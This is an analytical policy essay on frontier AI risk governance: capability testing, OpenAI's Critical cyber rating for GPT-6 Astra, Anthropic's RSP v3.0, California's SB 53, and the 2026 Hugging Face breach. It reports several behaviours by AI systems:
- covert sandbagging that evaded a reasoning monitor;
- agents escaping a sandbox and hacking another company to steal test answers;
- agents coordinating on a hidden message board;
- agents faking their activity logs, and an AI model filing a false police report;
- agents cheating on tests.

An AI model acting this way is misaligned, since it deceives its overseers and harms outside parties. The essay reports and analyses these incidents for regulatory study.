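Better drafting would fix only some of the problems with these frameworks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes problems caused by poor implementation from those where scientists lack agreement or where AI practice conflicts with established risk management. Regulators can press a company that neglects an agreed practice, but they have much less basis for doing so where none exists. The paper describes existing methods for anticipating misuse of frontier models as immature. Most organisations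 do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and found a similar gap in risk modelling, which traces how a hazard could lead to harm and estimates the probability. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and experts disagree about which methods qualify. Nuclear engineers break an accident down into smaller failures, estimate the probability of each and combine them. This works because they can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose model in open-ended use. One alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that analysts update as evidence arrives, but experts have to supply many of the starting probabilities, and well-calibrated estimates are hard to get.

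As a result, two companies could assess the same model by different methods, reach opposite conclusions and both claim to have complied. Jackson and colleagues want independent evaluation, tiered disclosure, and institutions that maintain risk models over time.

### Whether the tests can be trusted

Risk models also need reliable capability tests, which have become harder to interpret. A result normally shows a model's minimum ability, since better tools or more time might improve it. Other faults in a test can inflate scores. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in its training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the intended flaw but succeeded with a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

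Safety training also makes the scores harder to interpret, because a model that refuses to answer looks less capable than it is. On one biology test, Astra scored 63%, below the expert level of 80%, but its score was 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct.

Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that in its written reasoning Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one effort setting and 51% at a higher one. Astra rarely misbehaved in Apollo's tests, but Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, partly because Apollo had only a few days to test it.

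OpenAI also instructed Astra to underperform and to hide it. On one set of questions, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly. Astra did not hide its underperformance when testers mentioned the monitor without instructing it to hide anything. In another test, though, it sometimes wrote down less of its reasoning when told about a monitor.

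A good score on a new, uncontaminated test is strong evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, but a poor score is much weaker evidence that it lacks one. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A cautious company can treat a threshold as crossed whenever it cannot rule that out, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber abilities.

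### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that its unreleased model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded by September 1 that Astra qualified. It released the model two days later.

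Because of the rating, OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, encrypted the stored versions of the model, and extended monitoring to its training and testing. Astra also had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. OpenAI had already stopped some frontier training for two weeks that summer after the Hugging Face breach, in which its models broke into another company's systems during a test. It did not restart one large training run until August 28.

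For customers, OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and added monitoring that can stop a task midway. In tests designed to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI intended further filters and account checks to catch the requests Astra did not refuse.

Crossing the top threshold therefore delayed and restricted the release but did not prevent it. Astra launched 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI rated the model, selected the safeguards and decided that they were sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, also disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The company went ahead largely because Astra had done better in alignment tests, although such tests can be unreliable when a model is aware that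 it is being tested.

Outside testers agreed that the model was a large advance. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that success on its "Hard" cyber challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with Astra. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges.

On December 1, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published more striking results from Zero Energy, a test that simulates the hardened network of a company doing sensitive research. The network has no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain control of the research systems and worked out the method themselves. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI also rates as Critical, succeeded in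 all 12 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test. In the spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's easier simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

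AISI ran the test with the models' safeguards off and no human defenders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the researchers intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

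Even so, AISI's results support OpenAI's rating, because a new attack on a hardened network, starting from a general goal, is close to the second definition of Critical. They are much less informative about risk, because AISI measured what the models can do for an attacker who has already got past every safeguard and did not estimate how many attackers could do so. The results also appeared three months after the public release of GPT-6 Astra, too late to inform the release decision.

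### Anthropic's retreat from a unilateral pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that early versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 removed that commitment on February 24, 2026.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two standards differ most for models that could automate research. For these models, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to conduct ambitious security research, keep detailed logs of its AI development, assess alignment and publish reports with outside review.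 The company says it cannot commit unilaterally to meeting the industry standard.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor cites an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It kept some commitments that apply when it is confident that competitors are doing the same. It also promised a risk report every three to six months, and clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it chose.

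According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outside observers considered this a broken promise. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, and critics asked why other developers should accept a constraint that Anthropic had found too burdensome.

Anthropic is right that one company's pause does little about the risk from other companies' models, and could make matters worse if a careless rival took the lead. But the freedom to pause is a poor substitute for a commitment. Under the old policy, employees and regulators knew in advance what should happen when safeguards fell behind, so they could object if it didn't. This protection was always incomplete, because Anthropic itself judged whether a model had reached a threshold, and its tests were becoming less able to determine that.

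The policy itself concludes that the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. A law that only holds each company to its own framework does not achieve this, because a company can make a violation less likely by promising less.

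## California's SB 53: catastrophic risk and enforceable disclosure

California adopted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The law took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and the Attorney General can sue developers that break their framework or mislead the public about how they follow it. The law does not set a safety standard or give the state power to block a release.

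Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that the bill passed without SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Anthropic supported the bill, while OpenAI opposed it. In August 2026, however, OpenAI asked California to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

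### The definition of catastrophic risk

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things listed in the law.

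"Foreseeable" excludes dangers that nobody could have anticipated, though the statute does not specify whose foresight counts. "Material" presumably excludes remote risks. The Act sets how severe the outcome must be, but it gives no probability at which a risk becomes material and leaves that judgement to the developer. Suppose one model has a 10% chance each year of causing an incident that kills 60 people, and another has a 0.01% chance each year of causing one that kills a million. The expected deaths are 6 a year for the first and 100 for the second. Someone who looked only at probability might call the first risk material and dismiss the second, while someone who compared expected deaths would worry more about the second.

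The words "development, storage, use, or deployment" apply before release, so they cover theft of the weights and a company's own use of an unreleased model. Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment, so harm done by strangers with a downloaded copy can qualify. "Materially contribute" allows the model to be one cause among several, which matters most for weapons because a person would still have to do the laboratory work. The Act does not specify how large the contribution has to be.

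The casualty threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, so 51 serious injuries would meet it even if no one died. The July 2025 draft set the threshold at 100. The property threshold is $1 billion, twice the $500 million in SB 1047. Property includes intangible property, which would cover data, but a fall in share value does not count, so a cyberattack that cost its victim $400 million to repair and reduced its market value by $5 billion would not meet the threshold.

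The single-incident requirement excludes gradual or dispersed harm. If 2,000 criminals each used a model to steal $1 million, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. Damage to users' mental health over months of conversation would not qualify either, however many people it affected. The Act does not define "incident", so a court would have to decide whether a coordinated attack on fifty hospitals was one incident or fifty.

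The three listed routes narrow the definition further. In the first, a model gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In the second, it acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it. In the third, it evades the control of its developer or user.

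These routes treat biological and digital weapons differently. The definition covers a model that coaches a terrorist through making a pathogen, but probably not one that coaches a hacker through shutting down a power grid, even if hundreds of people die, because the hacker is supervising the attack. SB 1047 would have covered the power grid attack if the model had given precise instructions. It also covered autonomous conduct that would be a crime of recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. Under SB 53, an AI system that ran a chemical plant carelessly and released toxic gas might match none of the listed crimes, since the human equivalent would usually be manslaughter, which is not listed. The legislature also dropped SB 1047's final category, which covered other harms of comparable gravity.

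SB 53 then excludes lawful activity by the federal government, such as a military operation, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. The most important exclusion covers information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is, roughly, any general-purpose model, whatever its size. The words "other than a foundation model" fix a problem that the Assembly committee had left unsolved in SB 1047, which was that information online might itself have come from an AI. They also keep the exclusion from widening with each model release, because a developer cannot excuse its model's advice by saying that a competitor's chatbot already gives it. As in SB 1047, the exclusion does not cover advice that a model pieces together from scattered public papers.

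SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model found to pose an unreasonable risk, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines only what they must assess and disclose. Under SB 53, a developer may find that its model poses a catastrophic risk and still release it, if its own framework permits this and it describes the risk honestly.

### What developers owe, and for which models

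A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to pass that threshold. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Who owes it | Which models it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Models above 10^26 |
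| Publish basic facts at release, such as intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | Models above 10^26 |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators at release | Large frontier developers | Models above 10^26 |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Large frontier developers | Models above 10^26 |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | All frontier developers | Models above 10^26 |
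| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Models above 10^26 |
| Make no materially false statement about following the framework | Large frontier developers | Those the framework covers |
| Refrain from retaliating against protected employees | All frontier developers | Any foundation model |

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including its capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, its use of outside assessors, its security for unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The Act requires only a description, so a company that does very little outside assessment can comply by saying so. The Assembly committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

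Some of the information is not made public. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years. They send the summaries about internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish risk assessments for internal models.

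### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

A large frontier developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it does not publish or send a required document, does not report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Only the Attorney General can seek this penalty. Frontier developers with less revenue also have duties but are not subject to it.

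Suppose one company promises in its framework to give outside testers two weeks with every new model, and a second company promises nothing about outside testing. If both release a model after three days of outside tests, only the first has broken the law, although the public is equally exposed to both models. The state can punish the first company without showing that three days were too few or that the model is dangerous.

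SB 53 is stronger in one respect than SB 1047, which allowed fines only after a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for failing to follow its own framework even if nobody was hurt. The statute is also stricter about these failures than about false statements. A developer can defend a false statement by showing that it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, but the statute provides no such defence for failing to follow a framework.

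A $1 million fine under SB 53 is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. SB 1047's fine for a first violation could have reached about $10 million even for the cheapest model it covered. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, so the Attorney General might argue that each model, or each broken promise, is a separate violation. A lawsuit also brings publicity and forces a company to hand over documents, which probably worries developers more than the fine.

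### Whistleblowers

Because SB 53 requires no audit, the state relies heavily on employees to report when a company has broken its framework. The Act forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee", meaning one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee may report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act, but the belief does not have to be correct.

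Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give monthly updates to the person who made the report and brief officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report.

In court, the employee must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. The court can order temporary relief while the case continues and award legal fees to an employee who wins.

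These rules are much firmer than the fines, but they protect few people. An engineer who notices a problem outside their own job is protected only by California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of legal violations and has no specific provision for catastrophic risk. An earlier version of the bill protected contractors, but legislators removed them. The rules also don't protect disclosures to journalists.

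### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) rates the model High in biology, as OpenAI had rated other recent models, but not in AI self-improvement. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that chief executive Sam Altman described it as the first model to reach High in cybersecurity.

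OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards at that level to keep a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, thereby breaking a promise that was now binding.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous but said it had meant to require these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, based on proxy tests and its own experts' opinion, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it.

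The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

A court would have to decide what the framework meant before it could decide whether OpenAI had followed it. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no equivalent rule for frameworks. If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, the case would depend on autonomy, and most of the evidence about that comes from the company's own tests and experts. If the court rejected that reading, OpenAI's good faith would help against a charge of making a false statement, but the Act's wording does not extend that defense to a charge of breaking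 the framework. The Attorney General would also have to show that the model used more than 10^26 operations, a point missing from Nolan's account.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have become public since. The lack of public action doesn't show who was right, but it suggests that a framework is hard to enforce when the company that wrote it can explain afterwards what an important sentence meant.

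OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* complicates later disputes. If a company keeps one document for legal purposes and another for its main safety decisions, breaking a commitment in the second may be punishable only if the first incorporates that commitment.

### Low promises and "trust but verify"

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticises SB 53 because it lets a company promise little and then change the promise. The law's text supports this criticism. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. No official has to approve the change or accept the justification. On a literal reading, a company could weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish the change four weeks later. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, made a similar point when accusing OpenAI,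 arguing that the law requires only that a company adopt a plan of its choice, describe it honestly and follow it until the company changes it.

Specific promises carry the most legal risk. Whatever its reasons, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, it also removed a promise that someone might later have accused it of breaking.

The best defence of SB 53 is that it was never meant to settle how safe frontier models must be. Bommasani and colleagues described their approach as "trust but verify", and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, develops it into a guide for putting the law into practice. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then check their claims. The accumulated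 evidence should help legislators write better rules, which makes SB 53 a response to the evidence dilemma. On this view, companies can update a framework as models change, whereas a fixed standard written in 2025 might have been obsolete by the end of 2026.

The argument for trust is reasonable, and a weak framework that everyone can read is easier to criticise than a secret one. But the Act's provisions for verification are much weaker. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but the Act gives it no power to test models or inspect companies. Legislators removed the audit requirement, although California passed separate laws on AI auditors in 2026. The first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027. The Carnegie report concludes that California must strengthen independent assessment and ensure that the government receives enough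 information about serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

Verification also depends on the Attorney General's staff and powers. In February 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability programme (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). In November, he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, which SB 53 did not cover. Senator Wiener, the law's author, calls the omission a mistake (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

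The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and ignoring its own internal policies. This is close to the conduct that SB 53 penalises, but the complaint's caption cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonk (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* that the suit seeks $2,500 per violation. SB 53's maximum is 400 times as much. The suit also asks for an injunction and an order to remove the danger, and SB 53's penalty clause provides for neither.

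The complaint also illustrates how difficult checking can be. It alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI told CBS News that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to share information (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

### Whether 10^26 still catches the leading models

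On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company explained that better algorithms had contributed more to recent gains in capability than computing power had.

Once a company has trained one model above the threshold, it remains a frontier developer even if it later trains only smaller models, because the definition has no expiry date. But almost all the duties apply only to its models above the threshold. For a Claude model below it, SB 53 would not require Anthropic to publish a risk assessment at release or report an incident. The company may do both voluntarily, but the state could not fine it for stopping. The clear exception is the whistleblower chapter, which refers to foundation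 models instead of frontier models. A covered employee at a frontier developer can therefore report a catastrophic danger from a model of any size.

Whether the Act can enforce a framework's voluntary commitments about smaller models is less clear. The penalty clause applies to failure to comply with a framework and does not mention model size. Yet the Act defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and defines that risk as coming from a frontier model. A developer would probably argue that the law therefore does not cover promises about smaller models.

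Some models whose original training run falls below the threshold still count as frontier models, because the total also includes any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies afterwards. If a company uses 6 × 10^25 operations on a base model and 5 × 10^25 on later training, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model, even though neither stage reaches the threshold alone. The statute does not mention distillation, so distillation probably remains a way to stay below the threshold. Anthropic's figures may not follow the statute's method exactly, so a few of its models could be on the other side of the threshold.

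Outsiders can't easily tell whether SB 53 covers a model, because developers don't have to publish how much compute they used to train it. Anthropic says that public estimates for its models have typically been too high, so someone relying on them could have wrongly assumed that the law covered some of those models.

The legislature expected the threshold to become outdated, though in a different way. In its findings, it warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation, but it did not mention frontier models that need less computing power than the threshold. The California Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It must consider criteria similar to those of Bommasani and colleagues, including early notice to developers and verification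 by outsiders. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The final version removed that power, so the 10^26 threshold will remain until the legislature votes to change it.

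## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach: a serious incident that state law did not require to be reported

SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without waiting for instructions at each one. These agents had no instructions to attack Hugging Face. California's emergency office later concluded that the event fell below the law's reporting threshold.

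### The breach and similar incidents

OpenAI was running an internal test of the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it never intended to release. It turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks so that it could measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI (2026), the models escaped the closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

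Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, dating from July 9 to 13, according to Dubach (2026). The California Attorney General says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were secretly using to communicate, and that about 700 joined the attack.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, before it knew whose models were behind it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with the public models it hosts. OpenAI identified its own models as the source on July 21 and added a week later that they had also used four accounts on four other services.

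Accounts of the discovery differ. OpenAI wrote in July that its security team had found the unusual activity internally. The state's complaint says OpenAI claims to have realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Both could be true if staff noticed the activity without knowing where it led. The date of discovery matters because SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident.

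Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. A lawsuit by four non-profit groups, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists several more cases, including one in which an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health database and another in which an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

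OpenAI has told California's Attorney General that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the company's own count of losses of control, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically, although only California's law was in force in July. The definition has four categories:

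1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

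The breach was a loss of control in any ordinary sense, but it did not fit the third category because nobody was hurt, and it did not fit the first or second either. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine each element of the fourth category and conclude that the breach might meet any single element but is much less likely to meet them all.

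They thought deception was possible because the models had got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But the models might just have used every means available, and in July no public evidence showed whether the models had tried to hide what they did. Better evidence came in late August from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit research groups that OpenAI had allowed to investigate. They found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. A false log misleads whoever monitors the system, so this element looks considerably stronger than it did in July.

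The second element concerns whether the law's exclusion for evaluations covers OpenAI's test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the exclusion as covering the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking on a set task in a closed environment and, as far as they know, had not planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, because the law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. Under the broader reading, a developer would not have to report unexpected deception during any safety test.

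According to Arnold and Llerena, the hardest element to satisfy is materially increased catastrophic risk. The breach caused limited financial damage and no injuries, far below SB 53's thresholds of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. They add that a greater ability to hack cannot satisfy this element by itself, because most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible harm to some degree.

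There is a reasonable argument that SB 53 did require a report. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the breach involved both. The incident needs only to demonstrate the added risk, not create it. Arguably, the risk rose when OpenAI trained models capable of such an attack, and the breach revealed the increase. But the statute does not specify a baseline for measuring the increase, so a developer that preferred not to report would also have a reasonable legal argument.

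### The state's answer

At a hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the legislature did not intend SB 53 to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. METR and Redwood had not yet published their evidence of false logs when Snow testified. His answer fits the law's text, but it is one official's view, and a court could disagree.

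Even if the law had applied, the public would have learned nothing from the required report, because developers report to the state. Arnold and Llerena note that these reports need to contain little more than a date and a brief summary. The 15-day deadline, counted from the last recorded activity on July 13, would have fallen on July 28, a week after OpenAI's voluntary announcement. New York's law will allow only 72 hours.

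When a developer reports nothing, the state also cannot tell whether the developer had no serious incidents or decided that its incidents fell outside the definition. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### Danger before release

Arnold and Llerena observe that by the time an incident has killed or injured many people, the public and the government already know about it. Yet the incident category reflects an assumption that reports are worth requiring mainly after people have been hurt. Earlier reports would have been more useful. OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, about two months before the attack, and IBTimes UK reports that the state's complaint dates the access to Australian government data to June. SB 53 did not clearly require a report of either. Early reports might not have prevented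 the July attack, since the emergency office cannot order a company to stop a test, but they would have given officials a reason to ask questions.

SB 53 also ties its main public disclosures to a model's release, while developers give the state only confidential summaries of their assessments of internal use. A duty to publish a risk assessment at release could not have covered OpenAI's prototype, because the company did not plan to release it.

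The models were also more dangerous inside the company than they would have been outside it, because OpenAI had removed their safeguards. Developers have to do something similar to find the limit of a model's abilities. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to widen as developers use their strongest systems to speed up their research.

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach, which is plausible. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of technical controls, and it did not require deception or injury. But an incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument about severity. The bill's ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk would not have applied,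 because it exempted training and evaluation. The bill's duty to secure models before training and its annual audits from 2026 were more relevant.

### What a better reporting rule would cover

Safety researchers distinguish harm events from near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats both as incidents and distinguishes them from hazards, which are faulty conditions that have not yet led to anything. For example, a test environment with an unknown flaw is a hazard, and an agent that escapes it without affecting anything outside is a near miss. The Hugging Face breach was a harm event for Hugging Face and arguably a near miss for everyone else. Three of the four categories in state law cover only severe harm events.

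Arnold and Llerena would have developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. This includes unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Developers would report model theft and loss of control even when nobody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena would not make "loss of control" or "deception" a necessary condition for reporting, because both are hard to prove and often depend on facts that only an investigation can establish. An agency with limited rulemaking power could adjust the list, since some events will become less informative once people understand them.

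A wider definition would still produce reports with little detail unless the law also specified what they must contain. To judge how alarming the breach was, outsiders need to know how secure the test environment was, what instructions the models had and how their safeguards differed from those of public models. They also need to know how long OpenAI took to notice the breach and whether there had been earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena want authorities to have investigative powers, because nobody can list every relevant question before an incident.

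The outside investigation of the breach illustrates why. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report provides good evidence about what the agents did but much less about whether OpenAI was careless, which matters more to a regulator.

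Investigators also need records. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what evidence they must keep. In early August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, sent OpenAI a letter telling it to preserve all material about the breach (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Officials can send such a letter only after they hear about an incident, and if the company never mentions it, the logs may be gone by then. A standing duty to keep records would apply whether or not officials knew about the incident.

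Information also has to reach someone who can use it. Some state laws limit the sharing of companies' assessments of internal use. Arnold and Llerena criticise these limits because the federal government would normally lead the response to a national security threat. They also recommend sharing information with allies and with companies that may have the same vulnerabilities.

### The costs of reporting too much

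A broad reporting rule could overwhelm officials. A small office could probably read a page on each loss of control, even if one developer had more than 80, but it could not do so for every failed escape or attempt to cheat on a test. Before the breach, METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If developers had to report all such behaviour, officials could receive so many reports that they would learn to ignore them.

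People are also less willing to volunteer information to a body that may fine them for it. Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. For this reason, few of the systems are used both to help an industry learn from mistakes and to hold companies responsible. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two purposes. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

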